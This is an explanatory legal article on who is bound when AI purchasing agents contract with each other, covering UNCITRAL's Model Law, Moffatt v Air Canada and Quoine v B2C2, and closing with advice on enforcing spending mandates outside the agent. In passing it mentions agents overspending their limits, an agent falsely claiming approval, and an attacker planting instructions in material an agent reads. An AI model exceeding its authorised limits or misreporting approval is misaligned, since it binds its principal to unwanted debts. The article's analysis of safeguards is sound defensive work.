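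Commonwealth countries have a second model to copy, the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade. It covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, explains that the law is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws. The Commonwealth model too has no force until a legislature enacts it.

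For now, a buyer or supplier can't rely on Article 7 as law unless a national statute or a contract adopts the rule. UNCITRAL suggests that companies could use the Model Law's provisions as guidance when drafting their own agreements.

### The United States, Australia and Germany

US law is less definite about attribution than about human review. In their introduction to the Uniform Act, the commissioners wrote that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine", but also that law outside the Act determines whether a record is attributable to a person. Their comment on the definition of an electronic agent supports the supplier. In it, they call the agent a tool and say that, as a general rule, whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. Courts don't have to follow the comments to a uniform act, but they often consult them.

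In Australia, an electronic message generally binds the company that appears to have sent it only if that company sent or authorised it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The federal statute also preserves the ordinary law on actual and apparent authority. The buyer could therefore argue that it never authorised a message accepting $14,000. The supplier would probably reply that the buyer sent the message itself, through its own software, or that it gave the supplier good reason to believe the agent had authority.

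German law has no special statute on AI agents, so courts would apply the general rules on declarations of intent, the statements by which a person makes or accepts an offer. The German law firm Härting concludes that an AI agent has no legal capacity and that its declarations legally count as those of the company using it. The firm leaves open whether the company makes the declaration when somebody sets up the agent or only when a person takes some later step.

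A 2012 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice supports the firm's main conclusion. The case concerned a flight booking in which the customer had typed "still unknown" as the name of the second passenger. The court held that the person using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. It also held that the meaning of a message depends on how a human recipient could understand it in good faith, even if only a machine processes it. On that approach, a court would settle a dispute over what two agents meant by "deadline" by asking how a person in the trade would have read the messages.

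Härting is more cautious about an agent that departs from its instructions, for example by ordering ten times too many units or badly overpaying. The firm thinks the company might be able to cancel a declaration outside the scope it had set, but cites no decision on AI agents. The company would still start with a contract that it had to undo.

### Statutes that excuse a malfunction

Namibia gives companies a defence that the Model Law does not. Under section 32 of its *Electronic Transactions Act, 2019*, a message counts as a company's own if a system programmed to operate automatically on the company's behalf sent it, unless the company proves that the system "did not properly execute such programming". The Act took effect in March 2020, according to ITLawCo's *Electronic Transactions Act 4 of 2019 Namibia*. South Africa has a nearly identical rule in section 25 of its *Electronic Communications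 and Transactions Act, 2002*.

This defence might not help the buyer in the server example. If the developers built its agent to check the limit only at the start, the agent worked as programmed, even though the programming was poor. The buyer would have a better case if the agent was supposed to check the limit before closing the deal and a bug made it skip the check.

The rule is harder to apply to a language model that doesn't follow a written instruction. Suppose the buyer told its agent to spend no more than $10,000, and the agent read the instruction but still agreed to $14,000. The buyer would argue that the instruction was part of the programming, which the agent failed to execute. The supplier would answer that the programming is the model and the software around it, all of which ran normally. Both readings are plausible, and the statutes date from before companies used such agents.

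The defence is difficult to prove under Namibian law. The company has the burden of proof, and courts presume that software works correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Proof is even harder with language models, because an engineer may be unable to reproduce or explain the failure.

Section 32 has a second exception. A system does not count as programmed if someone's action caused it to send a message and the message was not a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that action. A company could rely on this if an apparently harmless add-on made its agent place orders. The exception would be harder to rely on for an ordinary overspend. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which shopping agents buying phones substantially exceeded the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. As such results become widely known, it becomes harder to call an overspend unforeseeable.

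The Model Law's approach seems better suited to trade between companies. A malfunction defence makes the supplier bear the loss from a fault that it could neither see nor prevent, and the buyer holds the evidence about the fault. A supplier worried about such defences might ask for human confirmation of every order, which would defeat the purpose of using agents. The defence is fairer when the buyer could not have prevented the failure either, but the buyer may then have a claim against whoever provided the software.

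### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company that denied responsibility for what its chatbot said is Moffatt v Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. According to another page of its website, the airline gave no such discounts after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

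Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for all the information there. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages.

Moffatt won because the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation, meaning it carelessly gave him false information and he lost money by relying on it. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had agreed a contract term on the airline's behalf, so the case does not establish that an AI agent's promises bind its company, though lawyers often cite it for that. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

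Moreover, the chatbot was dealing with a person. Moffatt read its answer, believed it and bought a ticket. When a supplier's agent reads a message from a buyer's agent, nobody at the supplier believes the message at that moment. The supplier may rely on the deal later by packing the servers or turning away another customer, but a court would have to find that reliance in the company's actions after the agents had finished.

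The server supplier is better placed than Moffatt in another respect, because it had nowhere to look up the buyer's limit. Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the airline's website, and the tribunal still did not expect him to check one page against another.

The Singapore courts also treated software as a machine in Quoine v B2C2, but the dispute there was about the legal doctrine of mistake. The trading programs in that case had done exactly what their programmers told them to do.

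### The agent as a tool

Most of the laws and rulings above treat software as a tool and whatever it does as the act of the person using it. On this theory, the $14,000 deal binds the buyer, just as it would if an employee had typed the wrong figure into an order form. The $10,000 limit doesn't change that, because it is only an internal restriction on the buyer's software.

The theory works easily for a parking machine, because somebody chose the price and terms beforehand. Gilbert + Tobin ask whether it can extend to an agent that sets terms using its own judgement. They quote the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. A company that told its agent to "get us some servers" chose neither $14,000 nor a formula that produces it.

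Defenders of the theory can reply that contract law mostly judges intention by what the other side could see, and the supplier saw an acceptance from a system that the buyer had put into the market. The buyer wrote the instructions, so it would be strange to let it escape the deal because they were vague. That rule would also give companies a reason to instruct their agents badly.

The theory also gives no weight to what the supplier knew, and this weakness is harder to answer. If the supplier had learned about the $10,000 limit and let the agent agree to $14,000 anyway, the acceptance would still be the buyer's act. To reach a fair result, a court would have to use some other rule, such as the law of mistake.

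A variation, which Gilbert + Tobin attribute to a scholar named Oliver, treats the buyer's use of an agent as an open offer to contract on whatever terms the agent negotiates. This avoids having to ask what the software intended or believed. It also makes the buyer liable for the $14,000, since the buyer never told anyone that its offer had a limit.

But few companies would knowingly make an offer like that. Gilbert + Tobin mention a customer who persuaded a US car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar, and hardly anyone would think the dealer had offered to sell at any price. Oliver could answer that a court should read an offer as a reasonable person would understand it, which would exclude absurd terms. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable customer should have believed, which is close to the test agency law uses. The theory is also hard to apply when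 both companies use agents, because each has made an open offer and it is unclear which accepted the other's.

### Agency law by analogy

Another approach is to apply the rules for human agents. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed. The agent may also have apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has permission to act.

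The buyer's agent had no actual authority to spend $14,000 after the limit fell to $10,000. But the buyer had registered it on the marketplace, given it the means to place orders, and perhaps paid for earlier orders of a similar size. Nothing suggested a limit to the supplier. The supplier could reasonably believe that the agent had permission, so the deal would bind the buyer. The change during the talks makes no difference, because the supplier knew neither limit.

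If the buyer had told the supplier at the outset that its agent could not spend more than $10,000, the supplier could not reasonably have believed otherwise, and the deal would not bind the buyer. The main advantage over the tool theory is that the result depends on what the supplier knew or should have known. The one-dollar car is also easy to deal with, because no sensible customer would believe that a dealer had authorised that price.

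The obvious objection to applying agency law is that it requires the agent to be a legal person, which software is not. Scholz answers that courts could treat algorithms as "constructive agents" and use agency rules to decide what the company owes, without recognising the algorithm as a person. The legal commentator Mortimer makes a similar proposal, limited to the formation of contracts. Oliver objects on more practical grounds, warning that judges would sometimes have to decide what a program intended or believed, which would make cases unpredictable and expensive.

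The analogy is also strained when the agent describes its own authority. A human agent can't create apparent authority simply by claiming to have it, because the other party's belief in that authority must come from something the principal did. Suppose the supplier's agent asks whether the buyer has approved $14,000, and the buyer's agent wrongly answers yes. If the software is like a human agent, that answer alone doesn't establish authority, but if it is the buyer's tool, the answer is the buyer's own statement and the supplier can rely on it. A court that mixed the two theories would have to choose between these results.

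Apparent authority also depends on what the other side believed, and a supplier that used an agent may have believed nothing about this order. UNCITRAL considered a similar problem while drafting the Model Law. One suggestion was that a company's state of mind could be inferred from how it designed its system and the circumstances in which it used it. UNCITRAL decided against a rule and left the matter to judges. If a court adopted this suggestion, a supplier whose agent checked each buyer's authority would be in a stronger position than one whose agent accepted every order.

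Agency law is most helpful for terms the instructions never mentioned. A human buyer's authority usually extends to whatever is normal for the job. If companies normally buy maintenance along with servers, a purchasing manager could probably accept a one-year maintenance contract without asking. It is hard to say the same about an AI agent, because there is no settled custom yet about what AI purchasing agents may agree to that a supplier could rely on.

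### Legal personality for the agent

The most radical option is to make the AI system a legal person. Supporters point out that companies are already legal persons. Some commentators cited by Gilbert + Tobin argue that legal personality would make autonomous systems more accountable. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea in a 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law but did not propose it.

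The result for the server deal would depend on the role the law gave the system. If the system acted as the buyer's agent, ordinary agency law would apply directly. The buyer would probably still owe the $14,000, and could try to recover the extra $4,000 from the system for exceeding its authority. If the system made the contract for itself, the supplier could claim only against the system. In either case, the claimant could recover money only if the system had some.

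Even if a legislature required somebody to give each system capital or insurance, companies could still use their systems as scapegoats, which is Mortimer's main worry. A company could give its purchasing agent only the money the law required, keep the good deals and let the agent default on the bad ones. Air Canada's position, as the tribunal understood it, shows that this worry is realistic, since the airline was already trying to shift responsibility to software without any law to support it. Mortimer also fears that legal personality for machines would change how people value their own.

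Companies can achieve something similar under existing law. ClawBank's incorporated agents, for example, work through ordinary legal entities, so the entity is the party to the contract and the agent is software it uses. If such an entity agreed to buy servers for $14,000 and had $3,000 in the bank, the supplier would have a valid contract but little chance of collecting the money.

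## When a company can escape a deal its agent made

Even after a court has treated an agent's acceptance as its company's own act, the company may still be able to escape the deal by showing that it made a mistake the counterparty knew about, that the two companies never agreed on the same thing, or that the terms are too unfair to enforce. It can also ask the counterparty to cancel. An overspend alone is rarely a legal defence if the counterparty had no reason to suspect that the agent was overspending.

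### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on mistakes in deals between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other traders had somebody to deal with. Its Quoter Program used prices from other exchanges to place these orders. B2C2 traded on the exchange through a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself.

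Boonen's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It couldn't run if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold (both are cryptocurrencies). The market price at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Nobody received a warning, because the alert for such faults was off. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin,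 compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms said that a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning was not part of Quoine's contract with B2C2. Quoine therefore had to argue that the contracts between B2C2 and the two customers were invalid. Four of the five judges rejected that argument.

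### Whose knowledge counted

The majority accepted that the programs had made contracts, although nobody knew about the trades or their terms beforehand. It then considered the doctrine of unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known, provided that party also behaved unconscionably.

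Quoine failed to prove a relevant mistake. The majority held that the customers were not mistaken about the price, because both programs had arrived at it in the way their designers intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that assumption was not a term of the trades. The judges compared the case with an English one, Statoil v Louis Dreyfus, in which a company settled a shipping claim after using the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other company noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood because the date was not one of its terms.

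Quoine's argument also failed on the question of knowledge. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority considered whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he set the price to profit from that. The trial judge called this question the most troubling part of the case. He found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought trades at the fallback price were unlikely and had not considered in any detail what might cause them.

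The majority also considered anything B2C2 learned after writing its program but before the trades. If Boonen had discovered Quoine's fault on 18 April and left the program running to profit from it, the result could have been different. He found out the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15 with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the trades had already happened, so the majority gave this knowledge no weight.

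Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, considered the email the most important document in the case. He agreed that the trades were not void, but he would have set them aside in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. Any trader would have recognised a serious breakdown, and B2C2 did so as soon as somebody looked at the trades. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not accept that people who trade through them take on the risk of every obvious malfunction. He added that a court could refuse to undo such a trade if the program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

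The majority found it artificial to imagine a person watching the trades. The traders had chosen a system without human review and had not bargained for a right to review deals afterwards, so the majority saw no reason to give them one. This argument is strong on an exchange, where traders need to know immediately whether a trade stands. It is weaker for a purchase of servers, because the buyer is unlikely to have resold them by the next morning.

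### When a language model chooses the price

The majority's reasoning relied on both programs being deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. Boonen could work out in advance what his program would charge in an empty market. A company can't reliably predict what a language model will offer when it composes its offers as it bargains. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, argue that a test based on the programmer's knowledge becomes increasingly strained for such systems.

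Suppose the supplier's agent offers the $14,000 servers for $1.40 and the buyer's agent accepts. The engineers who trained the buyer's language model have never heard of either company. The buyer's manager told the agent to get the lowest price it could and did not think about pricing errors. If only these people's knowledge counts, the buyer did not know about the mistake and may be able to keep the servers. The legal scholars Low and Mik, whom the majority quoted, similarly argued that if a company had to know about a mistake when the contract was made, any company that contracted through software would be immune from the doctrine.

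The majority's test is more adaptable than this example suggests. The programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the exact one, and the knowledge of whoever was running the program also counts. With a language-model agent, a court could examine the buyer's instructions, test results and earlier deals. A buyer that told its agent to accept obvious pricing errors before the seller noticed would have the kind of knowledge the majority described. So would a manager who saw the supplier's faulty price list in the morning and left the agent running. Harsimar Dhanoa, a commentator whom Cheong and Zou discuss, would look at the contracting company's knowledge rather than the programmer's, particularly when the company chose and deployed the software.

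But these approaches only work against a buyer that planned to exploit mistakes or learned of one in time. A buyer that gave its agent an ordinary instruction and left it unsupervised would still have a good argument for keeping the $1.40 servers.

Language models also produce a kind of evidence that did not exist in Quoine. The buyer's agent might write in its working notes that $1.40 is probably an error and then accept the offer anyway. If a human buyer did this, the law would normally treat her knowledge as her company's. A court that regards the agent as a tool can't attribute knowledge in the same way, though the trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for software that might be said to have "a mind of its own". It would still be strange to ignore the notes. Even if they do not reflect why the agent accepted, they would at least show that the error was noticeable from the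 offer itself.

Mance's test seems better suited to language models, because a court would ask what a reasonable trader would have thought of servers at $1.40 and would not have to find a person who knew about the mistake. But results would be harder to predict when the price is less extreme. A price 40% above the market could be a mistake, the result of a shortage, or just bad bargaining, and companies that regret a deal would have a reason to argue that it was an obvious error. Mance's test also comes from a dissent, so no court has to follow it.

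The scholar Vincent Ooi suggests a middle position, which Cheong and Zou also describe. The company using the software would bear the risk of its failure unless the software made an obvious mistake that it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit.

### Article 8 of the Model Law

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting is similar to Ooi's proposal. It prevents a company from relying on something that the other company's automated system did if both of these conditions hold:

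1. The company whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The company that wants to rely on the action knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other company did not expect it.

Countries can adopt the Model Law without Article 8. UNCITRAL put the whole article in square brackets, with a footnote offering it to countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. Some participants in the drafting thought a separate rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law. Where the article applies, companies can agree to exclude it.

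According to UNCITRAL's guide, a company generally bears the risk of what its system does, and Article 8 is a limited exception. The first condition depends on what the company should have expected, not what it did expect. A court would consider the type of deal, trade practice, and perhaps the information the company had about its system. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the company to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms if it had known about the action from the start.

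The server buyer might fail the first condition. Its agent overspent because it checked the limit only once, which somebody could have discovered by examining how the agent worked. The buyer would almost certainly fail the second, since the supplier had no reason to think that $14,000 would surprise the buyer.

Article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, as well as strange output from a system working as designed. A company could therefore invoke it after an attacker planted an instruction in material its agent read, though it would still have to show that the counterparty should have noticed. The article does not cover a typing error by a person dealing with an automated system. UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic contracting has a separate rule for that.

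A company can also use the article against a single term. If the supplier should have realised that the buyer did not expect a three-year maintenance contract, the supplier could lose the maintenance contract without losing the sale.

Article 8 might not have changed the result in Quoine. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning. For the second condition, UNCITRAL's guide refers to what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known, but it does not explain whether that person should be watching the trades or absent, as B2C2's staff were. The disagreement between Mance and the majority could therefore recur under Article 8.

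### Errors under US law

In the United States, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual cancel a transaction after making a mistake in dealing with a company's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. Somebody who typed 80 instead of 8 into a supplier's ordering system could use this rule. Because the rule protects only individuals, a company could not use it if its agent made the same mistake.

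Another rule can help when both sides use agents, if the companies have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. A company that followed the procedure can avoid the effect of an error if the other company didn't follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. For example, the companies might agree to send every quantity twice and compare the two messages. Suppose the buyer's agent orders eight servers and sends the number twice, but a fault changes one message to 80. If the supplier ships 80 without comparing the messages, the buyer can avoid the larger order.

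Section 10 leaves all other errors to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law that judges often follow, a company can avoid a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake materially affected the bargain, and the company did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know about it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. This is more generous than the Singapore majority's approach, because the mistake need not concern a term. But a buyer that left its agent working from an old limit would struggle to show that it did not bear the risk.

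### When the agents meant different things

Two companies can also be clear about their own terms and still not have agreed to the same ones. In the English case of Raffles v Wichelhaus (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called Peerless. Two ships had that name, one sailing in October and the other in December, and the buyer and seller claimed to have meant different ones. The court ruled for the buyer, who did not have to accept the cotton.

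The server buyer and its supplier could have the same problem with "place order" if one uses it for a reservation and the other for a final purchase. A court would first consider what a reasonable person in the trade would have understood, which often settles the matter. If the phrase normally means a final purchase, the buyer has probably bought the servers, even if its own systems use the phrase for a reservation.

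If both meanings are reasonable and neither company had reason to know what the other meant, there may be no contract. But if the supplier knew from earlier orders that this buyer used the phrase for reservations, and the buyer did not know that the supplier understood it differently, the buyer's meaning should prevail. If both companies used agents, the evidence would probably come from their published message formats and past dealings, since no person took part who could say what they understood.

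A contract may survive a disagreement over a smaller point. If the companies clearly agreed on the servers and the price but not on whether "deadline" meant shipment or arrival, a court might supply a reasonable delivery date. If there is no contract, the buyer would still have to return the servers or pay what they are worth.

### Unconscionability

Cheong and Zou think that the law of mistake is too narrow for many disputes about automated contracts. They propose using unconscionability, which lets courts refuse to enforce some grossly unfair deals. The traditional form in Australia and England requires that one party was at a serious disadvantage and the other exploited it. Singapore's version requires an "infirmity", which can be physical, mental or emotional. A company with a badly configured agent doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, and the counterparty's agent may have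 taken advantage of the company without any person knowing.

Cheong and Zou therefore prefer to build on legislation. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits unconscionable conduct in trade and allows a court to judge a whole "system of conduct" without identifying a particular victim. In Productivity Partners v ACCC (2024), an online college had removed two enrolment checks that it knew protected students from misconduct by its advisers and from debts for unsuitable courses. The High Court of Australia found the college's conduct unconscionable, and one of the judges, Michelle Gordon, inferred the college's intention from the system it had chosen. A court could apply the same reasoning to a supplier that removed a check for pricing errors because the errors were profitable, even if nobody at the supplier knew about a particular sale.

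Cheong and Zou's other model is section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of sales law in nearly every US state. The section lets a court refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract or remove the offending clause. Courts consider both how the parties reached the deal and how harsh its terms are. Many use a sliding scale, requiring less evidence of unfair bargaining when the terms are very harsh. In Carboni v Arrospide, for example, a Californian court was prepared to act on slight evidence because the disputed $99,000 loan carried 200% interest.

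This approach would let a court act on the terms and the way a company ran its system, without having to find a programmer who foresaw the problem. But most of Cheong and Zou's examples involve consumers, and when two companies both send agents to a marketplace, it is harder to call one strong and the other weak. A small company might still succeed. An early Californian case on the sliding scale, A&M Produce v FMC, concerned a farming business that had bought machinery on the manufacturer's standard terms. A small buyer whose agent accepted seven years of support, hidden in pages of terms generated by the supplier's agent, might have a similar argument. It would have no such argument against a $14,000 price for servers that normally sell for about that much.

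### Three versions of the server purchase

At $14,000, the buyer has almost no legal grounds to escape the deal. The agents agreed on the price in plain figures, so there was no misunderstanding, and the supplier did not know about the buyer's limit. Even Mance's test would not help the buyer, because a reasonable trader would see nothing unusual in the sale or its price.

When a buyer's agent spends money without authorisation and the supplier did nothing to cause it, the case is hard because both companies have a fair complaint. It makes sense for the buyer to bear the loss, since only the buyer could have prevented it.

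A buyer that is bound by the deal may still owe less than the full $14,000. If it refuses the servers and the supplier resells them for $12,500, US sales law generally lets the supplier claim the $1,500 difference plus its extra costs. If the supplier had enough servers to make both sales, it may claim its lost profit instead. The companies can use these figures to negotiate a cancellation payment.

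At $1.40, the supplier is the one that wants to escape the deal. This would be straightforward if people had acted for both sides. In Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com (2005), a seller's website had listed laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854, and buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The Singapore Court of Appeal released the seller from the orders because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

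When both sides use agents, the supplier should escape the deal under Mance's test, and probably under Article 8. Under the majority's approach in Quoine, a supplier whose agent had misread the price list would have a better argument on mistake than Quoine did, because the price would not have come from a system working as designed. The supplier could still lose if nobody at the buyer had the necessary knowledge. A judge might avoid this outcome by deciding that no reasonable buyer would take $1.40 as a serious offer. A court is unlikely to enforce the sale, but Quoine shows that the supplier can't be sure.

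The third deal includes seven years of support that the buyer can't use and the supplier can't fully provide. The two companies can agree to cancel the deal. They don't need to prove a mistake or work out whose agent was at fault, because each gives up its rights under it in exchange for the other doing the same.

Cancelling is harder if someone else has relied on the deal. The supplier may have hired a contractor to provide the support, or the buyer may have promised the servers to a customer. Cancelling the sale does not cancel those contracts, so the companies have to decide who will pay for breaking them. If the supplier has sold its right to payment to a finance company, it may need that company's consent to cancel.

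### Accepting the deal afterwards

A company can lose the defence that its agent had no authority if it later accepts the deal. Lawyers call this ratification, and it has the same effect as permission given in advance. If the buyer learns about the $14,000 order and writes to the supplier to confirm it, the buyer can no longer use that defence.

A company can also ratify a deal through its conduct, most clearly by accepting, installing and using the servers while knowing that the agent exceeded its limit. Silence can be enough if a company that objected would be expected to say so. For example, a buyer risks ratifying a deal if it receives an order confirmation for $14,000, knows that the limit was $10,000 and says nothing for three weeks while the supplier prepares the goods. The companies may also have agreed in advance on a deadline for objections.

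Ratification normally requires the company to know the important facts. A warehouse worker who signs for a delivery probably doesn't know about the spending limit, so the signature alone should not ratify the deal. But if the buyer's purchasing manager sees the invoice, suspects a problem and chooses not to investigate, a court may decide that the company accepted the risk.

Automated systems make ratification harder to judge. One program might record the delivery, another match the invoice to the order, and a third pay it, all without any person learning that the agent had exceeded its limit. If ratification requires human knowledge, the buyer has not ratified the deal. But the supplier has received two or three signals that the deal was acceptable, and the longer this continues, the more reasonable its reliance becomes. A court might hold the buyer to the deal on that basis even without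 ratification.

The buyer can't ratify only the parts it likes. If it keeps the servers at a price conditional on the maintenance contract, it generally has to keep the maintenance contract too. It also can't wait indefinitely to see whether server prices rise. If the deal was not binding, the supplier can withdraw before the buyer ratifies it.

The law of ratification developed for human agents, so a court that treats software as a tool might instead say that the buyer accepted the supplier's offer by its own conduct when it installed the servers. The result would usually be the same. Similarly, a company can lose the right to set a contract aside for mistake if it discovers the mistake and carries on with the contract.

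### Getting the money back

If the buyer's agent has already paid, cancelling the contract does not automatically return the money. The sale is between the buyer and the supplier, but the payment also involves the buyer's instruction to its bank. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most commercial payment orders, such as wire transfers between companies. It does not cover card payments, which have their own dispute rules.

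Under Article 4A, a bank can charge its customer for a payment that the customer authorised. It can usually charge for an unauthorised payment too, if the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. If the buyer gave its agent working credentials for its account, the payment would pass the bank's checks. The bank has no duty to find out whether the agent should have agreed to buy the servers, so the buyer will rarely get its money back from the bank.

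The buyer can cancel a payment order if its notice gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before accepting the order. With a wire transfer, that may leave only minutes. After that, the buyer normally needs the bank's agreement. Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, the grounds for cancelling are also limited to cases such as unauthorised orders, duplicate payments, and mistaken payments of more than the recipient was entitled to. If the $14,000 contract is valid, the supplier was entitled to the full amount, so the overspend does not count as a mistaken overpayment.

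The buyer's main claim is therefore against the supplier. If the contract is void or a court sets it aside, the buyer can usually recover the payment as unjust enrichment, provided it returns the servers. If the contract stands, the supplier keeps the payment. Quoine also argued that the trades had unjustly enriched B2C2, but the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts. Even a buyer that wins may recover nothing if the supplier has become insolvent or disappeared.

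## Setting an agent's limits and enforcing them when it agrees

The law will often hold a company to a deal its agent made, so the company's best protection is to stop the agent from closing deals outside its mandate. To do this, the company has to write the mandate in a form that software can read, and send every acceptance through a program that checks it against the mandate. The agent still negotiates, but an acceptance goes out only if the program approves it.

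### Turning an instruction into a mandate

A manager might tell a purchasing agent to get eight servers for under $10,000. A human buyer would know, or ask, whether that includes delivery, whether she may place a second order, and how long the permission lasts. For an agent, the company has to answer these questions in advance and put each answer in its own field. The server buyer's mandate might look like this:

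| Part of the mandate | What the buyer might write | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Eight servers, from a list of four part numbers | The part number is on the list and the quantity is eight |
| Counterparties | Six named suppliers | The supplier's account is on the list |
| Price | $10,000, including tax and delivery | All payments due under the contract add up to no more than this |
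| Total spend | $10,000 across all deals this month | This deal, earlier deals and pending deals stay within the total |
| Duration | No payments or duties for the buyer after 60 days | The last date on which the buyer owes anything |
| Forbidden terms | Maintenance, exclusivity, automatic renewal | These fields are empty |
| Expiry | Friday at 5 p.m. | The time at which the acceptance would go out |
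| Right to delegate | None | The request comes from the named agent |

The price limit has to cover everything the company will owe. If the agent buys the servers for $9,000 and accepts three years of maintenance at $1,500 a year, the purchase price is within the limit, but the company has committed itself to $13,500. A limit on each deal doesn't stop repeated orders, like those for the 1,000 chairs, so the company also needs a limit on total spending.

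*Mandato* (2026) describes a signed mandate of this kind. It lists the tools an agent may use and restricts what the agent may enter in each one. A restriction can only require that an entry equal a set value, appear on a list, fall within a range or begin with certain characters, or that a field be present or absent. The mandate can also cap cumulative payments over a period. The design deliberately leaves out anything more complicated, so that a person can explain each decision in one line per rule, such as "Rejected: total $14,000, limit $10,000", which a manager can act on.

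Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance on such limits. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent's authority generally be narrow, limited to a period or session, and non-transferable. It also advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This rule might have caught the original mistake in the server purchase. If the manager could sign for only $15,000, the system would have rejected a limit of $20,000.

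If a company lets its agent pass work to helpers, Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each handoff. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent-coordination software that does this for money by deducting the helper's allowance from the parent agent's. An agent with $10,000 that gives a helper $4,000 has $6,000 left. An early version accepted negative amounts, so the same agent could have given a helper minus $4,000 and ended up with $14,000. The bug, fixed in the next version, shows that even simple limits need testing.

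Unlike a fixed-price purchase, a rented service keeps costing money until somebody stops it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) works through an example with running jobs and a growing bill, and concludes that the agent's limits must leave enough money and time to shut the jobs down. If the server buyer rented computing capacity at $50 an hour and needed four hours to shut it down, it would have to start the shutdown when the bill reached $9,800.

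### Terms that need judgement

Ordinary code can enforce every row of the table if the agreed terms arrive in matching fields, but it can't decide whether warranty terms are "reasonable" or a substitute server is "equivalent".

The company can sometimes replace a vague word like "reasonable" with something measurable. "Reasonable warranty terms" might become at least 24 months, with the supplier paying for return shipping. This rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, because it rejects a generous 23-month warranty and accepts a 24-month one that excludes the power supplies. A safer option is to accept only warranty texts that the company's lawyers have already approved, and to send any other text to a person.

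A second language model could also read the clause. IMDA prefers fixed rules, especially for riskier actions, but accepts that models can work better where a risk is hard to define, such as harmful content. For a contract, it makes sense to let the second model stop a deal or refer it to a person, but not to let it approve a term the mandate doesn't cover. The company loses some time if the model stops a good deal, but if the model could approve terms, a misleading clause might get past both models, particularly since different models often make the same mistakes.

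Forbidden terms are hard to check for because an agent can write them in many places. A program can confirm that the maintenance field is empty, but the supplier's agent might write the maintenance contract in a box headed "delivery notes". The form that records the final deal should therefore have no free-text boxes, or the program should refer a deal to a person whenever one of those boxes contains text.

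### Why a limit in the prompt is weaker

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write "do not spend more than $10,000" in its prompt, the text instructions it works from. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this soft enforcement, because it depends on the agent's cooperation. Under hard enforcement, software outside the agent tracks its actions and stops it at the limit, whether or not the agent cooperates.

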